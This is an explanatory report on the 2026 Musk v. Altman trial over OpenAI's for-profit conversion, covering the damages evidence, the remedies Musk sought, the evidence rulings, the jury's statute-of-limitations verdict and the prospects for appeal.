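Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge must keep out expert testimony that does not rest on a reliable method. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the 50% to 75% estimate and every figure that depended on it. They relied on *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), in which the federal appeals court ruled that judges should not presume expert evidence admissible. They also cited her 2022 decision in litigation over Apple's app store, in which she excluded testimony from an economist who chose a few convenient data points.

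At a hearing on 13 March 2026, the judge said a jury would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air", and added, "Do I find it convincing? Not really," according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit*, which quoted The Information. PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reported that she still said Musk could present the claim to jurors.

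Her written reasons followed on 25 March, in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with Wazzan but whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts. She answered the objections as follows:

- The lack of an accepted method did not rule him out, because startups are unusual to value and the facts of the case were relatively new. She noted that he had cited financial literature and had experience of funding startups through his own venture capital firm.
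- Whether he had picked convenient factors affected how much weight his evidence deserved, not whether anyone could hear it.
- A damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and leave other witnesses to prove what caused the gains. Jurors who found for Musk on only some claims could accept part of the estimate.
- She could deal with double counting after the trial. Musk could not recover the same money twice, and Wazzan's figures "merely" gave options for recovery.

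The judge's reasoning was strongest on letting Wazzan assume the defendants were liable, since a damages expert would otherwise have to try the whole case before calculating damages. She was less persuasive on the estimate. She wrote that Wazzan's report described how the four factors led to the range, but he had testified that he could not say how much any of them contributed. She also found that the record contradicted the charge that he had not compared Musk with others. His report did compare donations, but he admitted under oath that he had not valued anyone else's work. She did not discuss her Apple decision.

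Her order allowed Wazzan to testify and the defendants to challenge him, but it did not commit her or a jury to any part of his estimate. Either could have accepted that Musk deserved something and still have rejected the $500 billion starting point, the 50% minimum or the whole calculation.

Punitive damages punish a defendant on top of any other award. By then, the judge had barred evidence about anyone's wealth unless the trial reached the punitive damages stage, which she called "unlikely", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk Can't Argue Over Wealth In $38M Fraud Trial*.

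### Money for OpenAI's charity

In March Musk wrote on X that he would give the proceeds of any victory to charity and "in no way enrich" himself. That would still have let him choose the charity. On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he went further. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, told the court that he would seek nothing for himself and asked for five orders:

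1. OpenAI and any for-profit successor would have to honor its founding commitments to safety, open research and broad public benefit. The court would keep the power to enforce this against future product releases and fundraising.
2. Altman would lose his seat on the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman would lose their posts at the for-profit.
3. Altman and Brockman would hand the charity their equity and any other personal gains from the for-profit.
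4. Everyone else who had profited from the conversion, including Microsoft, would return those gains to the charity.
5. OpenAI would undo the conversion and operate as a nonprofit again. Musk called this the most fundamental request.

The April demand suited the charitable trust claim better than the January one. A court would normally restore money taken from a trust to the trust. Musk had already told the court that he had no right to get his gifts back, which made it hard to explain why the charity should pay him a large part of its wealth. The January demand had also let OpenAI portray him as raiding the nonprofit, and the April demand removed that argument.

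But it left him with almost no use for Wazzan's calculation. Wazzan had measured gains by the nonprofit and by Microsoft, and a payment from the nonprofit to itself would achieve nothing. Only Microsoft's share, $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion, was money that another defendant might have owed the charity. Musk now also wanted Altman's and Brockman's gains, which Wazzan had not calculated.

On 10 April OpenAI asked the judge to reject the changes, calling them a "legal ambush". It said Musk had pursued a single remedy for months and both sides had prepared their experts, witnesses and jury instructions around it. At the March hearing, the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether he was seeking the same remedy on all four claims, and he said he was. She then said he was not seeking any other kind, and he did not disagree.

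OpenAI exaggerated slightly, because Musk had reserved the right in January to ask for an injunction after the trial, and his 2024 complaint had also requested one. But he had not said what the injunction would require, and according to OpenAI, he refused to when its lawyers asked. The company had good reason to complain about learning only in April that he wanted its top two executives removed.

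OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing to seek these remedies. Under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal, and the attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited as precedents. OpenAI said that by now seeking money for the nonprofit, Musk was reviving claims on its behalf that the judge had already dismissed. Musk relied on a state statute that lets someone with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted in January that he could use that statute, but only to enforce the terms of his own gifts. A breach of those terms would not obviously justify court supervision of everything OpenAI did afterward.

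The request to undo the October 2025 restructuring was the hardest to reconcile with Musk's earlier position. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier changes, not that transaction. Musk had also persuaded the judge to keep the attorneys general's decisions from the jury. OpenAI's witnesses could say they had negotiated with the two offices, but not what the offices decided. At the March hearing, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had told the judge that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Their review would clearly have mattered if she were considering whether to reverse the deal they had allowed.

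### The remedies hearing

The jury would advise Gonzalez Rogers on whether the defendants were liable, and she would then decide the remedies without its help, Local News Matters explained. This made the dispute over whether a jury should decide Musk's disgorgement claim moot, and it removed much of the concern that Wazzan's figures would mislead jurors.

The headline number stayed the same after the change in April. At closing arguments, Bloomberg Government reported that Musk wanted as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit. Other outlets gave a higher figure. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that he sought up to $150 billion from Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, but did not explain the calculation. That figure is three quarters of the $200 billion that Brockman gave as the highest value of the nonprofit's stake. This may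 be a coincidence, and a figure calculated that way would make little sense as a sum owed *to* the nonprofit.

The judge also questioned the comparison with startup investing. AIChief's *Musk Taps C. Paul Wazzan for Damage Assessment*, a short summary of a report in The Verge, describes her asking Wazzan, the damages witness, how often Silicon Valley startups fail and how well venture capital firms usually do. He could not give her figures. Her questions bore on a basic problem with his model, because investors' enormous returns on successful startups partly make up for the ones that fail, and Wazzan had applied that reasoning to a single organization already known to have succeeded.

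On the morning of 18 May, the lawyers were in court arguing about remedies while the jury deliberated. The jurors had started at 8:30, and at 10:23 Gonzalez Rogers received a note and announced a verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed Musk's claims that day, so she never had to decide how much of OpenAI's value came from his $38 million.

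## The trial of April and May 2026

Musk's change of remedies in April affected both the form of the trial and the money at stake. In March, Gonzalez Rogers had expected nine jurors to decide four claims against OpenAI. By the time the jurors were seated, two of those claims remained, and the jury could only advise her.

### Dates, hours and jurors

On 7 January, Bloomberg Law reported that the trial was due to begin on 30 March, but by the ruling of 15 January the date had moved to late April. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, confirmed that jury selection would take place on 27 April. It gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases, including opening and closing arguments, and gave Microsoft eight. The court would sit from 8:30 a.m. to 1:40 p.m., Monday to Thursday, with two 20-minute breaks,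 so the 56 hours would take about twelve and a half court days.

The judge said famous witnesses would get no privileges and that everyone had to come in through the front door and go through security. She also made the two sides pay for the jurors' lunches during deliberations, which the court usually covers. "You have plenty of money to pay for it," she told them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026).

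Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reported that the 40 people in the jury pool had mostly negative or neutral opinions of Musk and Altman. Several particularly disliked Musk's work for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. The judge dismissed one man who said he could not set aside his feelings about Musk, but refused to remove others whom the lawyers considered biased. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, adding that many people did not like Altman either. The final jury had six women and three men.

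Musk spent that morning posting on X about "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman". The next day, before opening statements, the judge asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

### Why the verdict was advisory

Earlier in March, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to split the trial into phases and said only that the jury's finding on damages would probably be advisory. On 31 March she ruled that the $134 billion Musk wanted was an equitable remedy rather than a legal one, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026). The ruling rejected his lawyers' view and weakened any claim to a binding verdict, since judges decide equitable remedies. A week later Musk added requests that only a judge could grant, such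 as removing Altman and undoing the 2025 restructuring.

On 13 April the judge closed a hearing to the public without giving a reason and noted afterward that she might split the trial after all, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). The parties told her that they did not object to a split and that the jury should serve "on an advisory basis for all counts", according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026). She ordered the split on 17 April, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

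The jurors would therefore advise the judge only on liability, and she was free to reject their answers. In April, however, she wrote that if they found that Musk had sued too late, it was "highly likely" that she would accept the finding and rule for the defendants, as CP24's *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026) reported.

### The end of the fraud claims

Musk chose to drop his two fraud claims, although the judge had found in January that there was enough evidence of fraud to justify a trial. He first suggested dropping them in his proposed jury instructions. By 21 April he had agreed in a court filing to drop them, and had promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI "or any fund that he controls", according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026).

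*Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that the judge allowed Musk to drop his fraud claims on 24 April, three days before jury selection. Of the 26 claims in the November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Microsoft faced only the claim that it had aided the breach of trust.

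Musk told the court he wanted to "streamline the case for trial" and focus on the claims closest to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that he also had less to gain from the fraud claims by then. He was no longer seeking compensation for his own losses, so he could not ask for punitive damages, one of the main reasons to sue for fraud.

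Dropping the claims also meant Musk no longer had to prove that he had relied on the assurances of September 2017 despite his suspicions, or that they had cost him money. The disadvantage was that jurors would no longer have to decide whether Altman or Brockman had lied to him. Musk's lawyers still spent much of the trial attacking both men's honesty.

### What the jurors could hear

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California settled most of the evidence disputes in her second pretrial order, on 25 March. She repeatedly refused to allow a "mini-trial" on a side issue, but said she might reconsider if a party raised an excluded subject itself.

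The judge did not allow OpenAI to tell jurors what the attorneys general had decided about its restructuring. She wrote that the press releases about the outcome were hearsay and that neither side had called a witness from the two offices who could answer questions about it. OpenAI's agreement with California also states that it has no impact on other cases.

The judge similarly limited testimony about the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. The judge did not want OpenAI to use the investigation to support its case unless the jury could also examine how the firm had conducted it. This was probably the more damaging exclusion for OpenAI, because Musk's lawyers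 went on to make Altman's honesty the center of their case.

Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business practices, its chatbot Grok and his February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She found his role in a competitor "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial incentives, and excluded only a detailed examination of xAI's articles of incorporation.

She also allowed questions about Zilis's relationship with Musk, which his lawyer described as "at times a romantic relationship", because it was relevant to her credibility and to her role in carrying messages between Musk and OpenAI. OpenAI could ask whether Musk had been at Burning Man, the Nevada desert festival, during the 2017 negotiations, because that might show how much attention he was paying to them. It could not ask whether he had been taking ketamine. Musk had testified that he could not recall, and OpenAI had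 no other evidence that he had used the drug or of how it might have affected him.

The ruling with the most to do with AI concerned Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Musk's expert on AI safety. Russell proposed to tell the jury four things:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks.
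- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

OpenAI argued that none of this was relevant because Russell had no opinion on its own safety practices. The judge disagreed about the first three points, which she thought could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken charitable commitments by pursuing profit, but she excluded the fourth.

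At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had objected to an estimate that AGI carried an existential risk to humanity of 1% to 3% a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. That compounds to roughly 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that there was a risk. That reply made the testimony harder to defend, because an expert may not simply pass on other people's opinions. The judge noted in her order that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, and she thought they would prejudice the jury more than help it.

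Russell could therefore explain why a donor might want a charity to develop AI, and Musk's claims required no more than that. When Molo asked on 30 April what Russell could discuss, the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers.

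### What Musk said he had been promised

Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported that the jury heard more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders who had negotiated in 2017. In his opening statement, Molo complained that OpenAI was no longer open source, that it had become a for-profit company for the defendants' benefit, and that Microsoft's licenses would give Microsoft control of much of the intellectual property. Musk's side then began to present its evidence, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April.

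By the end of the trial, Musk's side said his gifts were for developing AI safely, as open source, for the benefit of humanity and not to enrich anyone. In January, his two terms had been that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. The later version specified what the money was for, but apart from open source, it was close to the purposes in OpenAI's founding papers. That made it easier for OpenAI to call his gifts general support.

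The judge's instructions to the jury may have made this harder for Musk. In January, her example of a gift that creates a trust was money given to a hospital for medical research. In May, she described a gift for research "on a particular disease" and contrasted it with a gift to the hospital generally. All OpenAI did was develop AI, so a gift to develop AI safely for everyone looks more like a gift to the hospital generally than one for research on a particular disease.

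Musk also told the jury that OpenAI could have a for-profit arm if that arm was "a small adjunct" to the nonprofit. He did not object to Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments, but said that with the 2023 deal the defendants "stole the charity" and "looted the museum". This position fit the 2017 emails better than a claim that he had always opposed a for-profit, but it was harder to prove because he had to show that he and the others had agreed on how large the for-profit could become. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered with exhibits showing that he had not objected to raising as much as $10 billion.

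The next witness was Jared Birchall, who had managed Musk's payments. On 30 April, lawyers asked him whether the donations carried restrictions. In her closing argument, Eddy told jurors that Musk was the only witness on either side who supported his account of the conditions. If she was right, Birchall's testimony had not supported it. Musk could have agreed on terms with Altman without telling Birchall, but Birchall's support would have been valuable because there was no written gift agreement.

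### Musk under cross-examination

On 30 April, OpenAI's side asked Musk whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. He called this a general practice among AI companies. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly", and added that companies commonly used one another's models to check their own.

Musk's answer had no bearing on what he and Altman had agreed about his gifts, but it gave jurors a concrete example of how closely his company competed with OpenAI. He had conceded that his company had used the technology he accused OpenAI of commercializing, while he was asking the judge to force OpenAI to become a nonprofit again.

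OpenAI argued that Musk had behaved no better than the people he was suing. According to Law360, OpenAI based this unclean hands defense on his efforts to hire its employees for a rival AI business.

OpenAI also told the jury that Musk had never given the $1 billion he promised, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That was not entirely fair, since he had made the pledge jointly with other backers, but the $38 million he gave was less than 4% of it. The shortfall made it harder for him to portray himself as a donor who had kept his side of a bargain.

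### Altman's honesty

Molo counted five witnesses who had called Altman a liar in sworn testimony: Musk, Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the two former directors' testimony as concerns about Altman's truthfulness, so Molo may have used stronger words than they did.

The judge had limited how Musk's lawyers could use the former directors' testimony. They could ask Toner and McCauley about their Economist article on regulating AI. They could not use passages in which McCauley read from a Wall Street Journal account of Altman's dismissal, because that would have used her testimony to put a journalist's reporting into evidence.

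Sutskever's criticism of Altman is harder to dismiss than that of the other four witnesses. He had taken part in the 2017 negotiations, and he had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, since his equity in the company was worth about $7 billion. Musk was the plaintiff, and Murati, Toner and McCauley had taken no part in the negotiations.

Molo put these accusations to Altman during the final week of testimony. OpenAI's lawyers called the tactic "character assassination", according to California Insider's *Closing arguments in high-stakes OpenAI trial focus on reputation, character*. Musk's side also criticized OpenAI's multimillion-dollar deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. These deals were more relevant to the claims than Altman's general reputation, because they suggested that the people running a charity's business had used it for their own benefit.

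Savitt conceded in his closing argument that board members had harshly criticized Altman in 2023 and that OpenAI had problems it needed to fix. He argued that, contrary to Molo's suggestion, those problems did not concern safety. Without the WilmerHale investigation, OpenAI had little independent evidence to offer in reply.

Musk had the burden of proving that his gifts had created a trust, and the attack on Altman's credibility did not meet it. Molo told the jury, "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." But jurors who disbelieved everything Altman said would still have needed a reason to believe Musk about the conditions. If they distrusted both men equally, Musk should have lost on that point.

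### Closing arguments on 14 May

Altman and Brockman were in court for the closing arguments. Musk was in China with President Trump, and Molo told the jury that Musk was "sorry he could not be here". Savitt said that his clients had come because the case mattered to them, while Musk had appeared only to testify.

Molo asked jurors whether they would walk across a bridge over a deep chasm if it were built on "Sam Altman's version of truth". He then argued that OpenAI's founding charter and website established what Musk's money was for. CP24 reported that Musk's side also relied on emails and press interviews. Any donor could have read the charter and the website, so Molo needed the private emails to show that Musk had obtained something more.

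Molo was more effective against OpenAI's best answer to the charge of stealing a charity, which was that the Foundation now held about $200 billion. Bloomberg Government quoted him as saying that a bank robber who takes a million dollars cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. He also pointed out that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing research. The bank robber comparison explains why the Foundation's wealth is not a complete defense. But it assumes that the charity would otherwise have had the money it allegedly lost, and OpenAI argued that it could not have created nearly as much value without a for-profit.

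While the jurors were out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers rebuked Molo for suggesting to them that Musk was not seeking money. She said Musk was seeking "billions of dollars of disgorgement", though for OpenAI's charity. She told Molo to take back the statement or "drop your claim for billions of dollars", and they later agreed that she would correct it for the jury.

Eddy said Musk was claiming that his donations had come with strings "strong enough to last forever". She concluded that he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). She used many documents to contradict his account, and told jurors that no document or other witness corroborated it. This was an overstatement, because his email of 20 September 2017 gives him some support, though he wrote it after making most of his gifts.

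Savitt attacked Musk's motives, saying, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way." He also mocked the idea that "the Midas touch of Elon Musk" had made OpenAI what it was.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeated his argument that the company had never known of any conditions on Musk's donations. "Now you know why. Because they do not exist," he told the jury. He recalled Sutskever's testimony that the difference between OpenAI's technology in 2018 and in 2024 was like the difference between an ant and a cat, and showed a picture of each. He argued that Microsoft had paid for much of that progress and so had helped OpenAI's mission rather than assisted in a breach.

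Molo had only a few minutes for his rebuttal, which he ended by saying, "Everybody has rights, even a very rich guy like Elon Musk." Gonzalez Rogers then gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions and sent them home until Monday. The verdict form contained eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI*. The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time.

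## The verdict on time limits and the appeal

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, so that people do not have to defend themselves over events that witnesses no longer remember. The period normally starts once someone has wronged the claimant and he has suffered harm. That would be unfair to a person who had no way of knowing about the wrong, so California courts apply the discovery rule, under which the period starts only when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it.

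"Reason to discover" means a claimant can run out of time before learning that anyone wronged him. Suppose a donor pays for a cancer ward and later reads that the hospital has closed it. A reasonable person would ask what happened to the money. If the donor does not ask, and learns five years later that the hospital spent it on offices, a three-year deadline has probably passed.

The jury instructions followed this rule. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) explains that OpenAI first had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before the cutoff date. Musk then had to persuade the jurors that before that date he "did not know of facts that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm, and could not have discovered those facts with reasonable diligence.

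### The three cutoff dates

Each claim had its own cutoff date, which depended on the legal time limit for that claim and on when Musk had sued that defendant. Local News Matters, whose reporters had the jury instructions and the verdict form, listed the dates.

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Limit | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman and Brockman) | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
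| Unjust enrichment (the same defendants) | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The American Bazaar gives the same three dates. MLex's summary of the verdict form gives August 2021 as the cutoff for every claim except the one against Microsoft. The 2022 date for unjust enrichment is more likely to be right, because it matches the two-year limit in the January ruling. Musk's lawyers had conceded at the January hearing that this claim rested on an implied agreement, and California allows only two years to sue over an unwritten obligation, compared with three for a claim based on fraud.

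Musk needed the jurors to accept that he had no reason to suspect a breach of trust before August 2021. Even if the state lawsuit he filed in February 2024 and later withdrew had counted, it would not have helped him much. It would have moved that date back three years from the filing, to February 2021, which is still later than all the main evidence against him.

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with those about time limits. Both sides had agreed to that order, according to The Ringer (2026). If the jurors found that the claims were filed too late, they did not have to answer the rest.

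### What Musk knew, and when

OpenAI's earliest evidence was Musk's testimony that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017, the year he stopped his quarterly payments. But OpenAI had no for-profit arm then, so there was not yet a breach to discover. His suspicion mattered mainly because it made his later failure to ask questions harder to excuse.

Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk did not respond to either. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California added in her January ruling that people close to Musk had also received information about OpenAI's plans.

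Musk did not answer the email, which leaves some doubt about whether he read it. His message to Altman on 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced the partnership, removes most of that doubt. After seeing press coverage, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in OpenAI's for-profit arm, but he did not object to the arm itself. He therefore knew, more than two years before the earliest cutoff, that OpenAI had a for-profit arm in which other people held financial interests.

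Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019, and Musk conceded at trial that he had known about it, Subburam writes. In September 2020, he complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He made his last payment for OpenAI's offices the same month.

The September 2020 post was the most damaging item on this list. The other items showed that Musk had received information, but in the post he publicly drew a conclusion from it that was close to the complaint he later brought to court. If the time limits ran from that post, Musk sued OpenAI about 11 months late for breach of trust and nearly two years late for unjust enrichment, and he sued Microsoft about 14 months late. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet", according to The American Lawyer.

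The defendants had to make this argument carefully because they also argued that Musk never had a valid claim. Local News Matters called the two positions "not completely contradictory". OpenAI could say without contradicting itself that if the 2019 partnership was a betrayal, Musk had known enough to complain about it then.

### Musk's explanation for the delay

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how far it had gone until 2023. The Ringer reported that at trial he described his realization in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. In The Ringer's view, the explanation was "lazily executed" and the jury paid it little attention.

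The account was also weak on timing, because a realization in early 2022 would have been recent enough for the charitable trust claim but too early for the unjust enrichment claim, which had a cutoff of August 2022. Musk was on safer ground with Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which OpenAI announced in January 2023, after both cutoffs. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that this deal was a "horse of a different color".

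To make 2023 the turning point, Musk had to explain why the earlier events had not troubled him. He testified that the term sheet had not alarmed him because a capped-profit company did not violate the nonprofit's goal. He said that after the post about Microsoft, Altman texted to reassure him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit. Subburam suggests that Musk could use such reassurances to justify the delay. If the reassurances were false, Musk would have some excuse for not investigating further.

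Musk's lawyers also argued that OpenAI had told him too little to put him on notice. In a March 2019 message, Altman assured him that all investors were clear they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI did not tell him that it was moving substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, or that the partnership's total profit cap was above $250 billion. Musk's lawyers called the public disclosures "bare bones" and the cap "illusory".

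This was the strongest part of Musk's case on timing, because a donor might reasonably accept a small commercial subsidiary but sue over a company that has absorbed nearly everything the charity built. But OpenAI had disclosed in its 2019 announcement that the partnership employed most of the staff and that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Nobody who read it could have taken Altman's line about never expecting a profit literally. The discovery rule also covers what a diligent person would have found out, and Musk was well placed to ask, since Zilis, who had carried messages between him and the other founders, had joined OpenAI's board by the end of 2020.

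The terms of Microsoft's investments do not clearly set the 2023 deal apart either. Daily Journal reported Musk's position that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until the 2023 investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. But according to the January ruling, that deal still capped Microsoft's return, initially at six times its investment. The 2021 deal had the same multiple, while the 2019 deal, which Musk found acceptable, allowed the highest return per dollar, at twenty times.

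Musk had better grounds for distinguishing the 2023 deal by its size. It was five times as large as the previous one and expanded Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Its cap would also rise by 20% a year, fast enough that it might never restrict anything. But these were differences of degree, and he had to convince the jurors that he had seen nothing worth investigating in the first $3 billion.

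Musk's explanation also depended on what OpenAI had promised. If the founders had agreed to have no for-profit arm, the breach was obvious by March 2019 and he sued too late. But he testified that they had agreed to keep such an arm small, in which case the breach came later and he might have sued in time. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told The American Lawyer that her side used the same evidence against him on both points. She said that long before he claimed OpenAI had promised to keep the for-profit a "small adjunct", he knew the mission would require many billions of dollars and had pushed for a for-profit that he would control.

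### Why the argument failed in January and succeeded in May

OpenAI had already argued in its motion for summary judgment, using largely the same documents, that Musk brought his fraud and unjust enrichment claims too late. Against the charitable trust claim, it relied instead on arguments about his standing and the purpose of his gifts.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether the evidence left any room for Musk's version. She had to assume that a jury might believe his testimony that he discovered the truth in 2023. She quoted an appeals court decision holding that a party seeking summary judgment on this issue has an "extremely difficult burden", because a jury normally decides what a person knew or should have known. The two sides' competing accounts each had some support, which was enough for a trial.

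At trial in May, nobody had to give Musk the benefit of the doubt. The jurors had watched lawyers question him about the term sheet and the 2020 post, and they could find his explanation unconvincing. Under the discovery rule, he also had the burden of proof. Evenly balanced evidence would have been enough in January to send the case to trial, but at trial it would have meant that he lost on this point.

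The result was uncertain beforehand. Before the verdict, reporters for Local News Matters gave three AI chatbots the jury instructions, the verdict form and their coverage, and asked how the jury would vote. Perplexity's chatbot predicted that the jury would find every claim too late. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT predicted that it would find Musk had sued OpenAI in time but Microsoft too late. After the verdict, the reporters tried a similar exercise with ChatGPT and Musk's chatbot, Grok, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. ChatGPT ruled for Musk, and Grok ruled against him on everything. The chatbots relied on news stories and had not seen any witnesses, so their answers are weak predictions, but they do suggest that a reader of the coverage could have decided for either side on OpenAI's time limits, and that the 2020 post made Microsoft's defense simpler.

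### The verdict of 18 May

The jurors decided unanimously on Monday 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation. They found that Musk had brought both of his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. Musk's damages expert had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted with the news, Daily Journal reported.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict immediately. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she told the court, according to Michigan Public. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot," Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers cheered and clapped.

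The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unclear which event they thought started the time limit running or which evidence persuaded them. They may have thought that Musk knew of the alleged breach by 2019 or 2020, or that he was unaware of it but should have investigated. They decided quickly, which suggests that they did not find the question difficult.

They stopped before reaching the rest of the form, so the verdict left all of these questions open:

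- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, and if so on what terms
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman broke those terms
- whether any of them had kept a benefit that fairness required them to return
- whether Microsoft knew of a breach and helped with it
- what the defendants would have had to pay or undo

The jurors also did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had lied to Musk in 2017, because Musk had dropped his fraud claims before the trial.

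The two sides disagreed over whether the verdict was merely technical. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only "on a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). Molo also called the defense technical and said that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive", not technical. He said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", and that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

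Musk was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, but "technicality" is a misleading word for a finding that depended on what he knew and when, and that followed three days of his testimony. Savitt went further beyond the verdict than Musk did. The jurors had to reject Musk's explanation for the delay, but they did not have to decide why he waited, and they made no finding about whether his account of the founders' promises was true. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that "the whole thing ended on a calendar", which is a more accurate description of the verdict.

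### Permission to appeal

The same day, Musk vowed to appeal and called the verdict a "terrible precedent", PBS reported. Federal litigants generally have to wait for a final judgment on all claims before appealing, and the trial had covered only the first phase of the case. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided.

That rule has two main exceptions. A trial judge can enter a final judgment on some of the claims if she finds no good reason to delay. She can also certify an interlocutory (mid-case) appeal if it concerns a disputed question of law that could control the outcome, though the appeals court can decline to hear it. Molo said after the verdict that an appeal should go ahead without waiting for the remaining claims, according to Piedmont Exedra.

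Savitt told The American Lawyer that by 22 May Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to bring an interlocutory appeal, and that OpenAI had opposed the request. This route was awkward for Musk because he had lost on a question of fact and would have to identify a question of law behind it. On 15 June, The Next Web (2026) was still reporting that his lawyers had said they would appeal. The case continued in Oakland, where Musk filed his answer to OpenAI's counterclaims in August.

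A party normally has 28 days after a final judgment to ask for a new trial and 30 days to file a notice of appeal. The verdict of 18 May did not by itself start either period.

### What an appeals court would review

An appeals court hears no witnesses and accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Showing that another judge might have decided differently is not enough. The court decides questions of law for itself. Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested Musk might have a difficult time on appeal because whether he had run out of time was a factual issue. The term sheet, the March 2019 email and the 2020 post would make it hard to call the finding clearly wrong.

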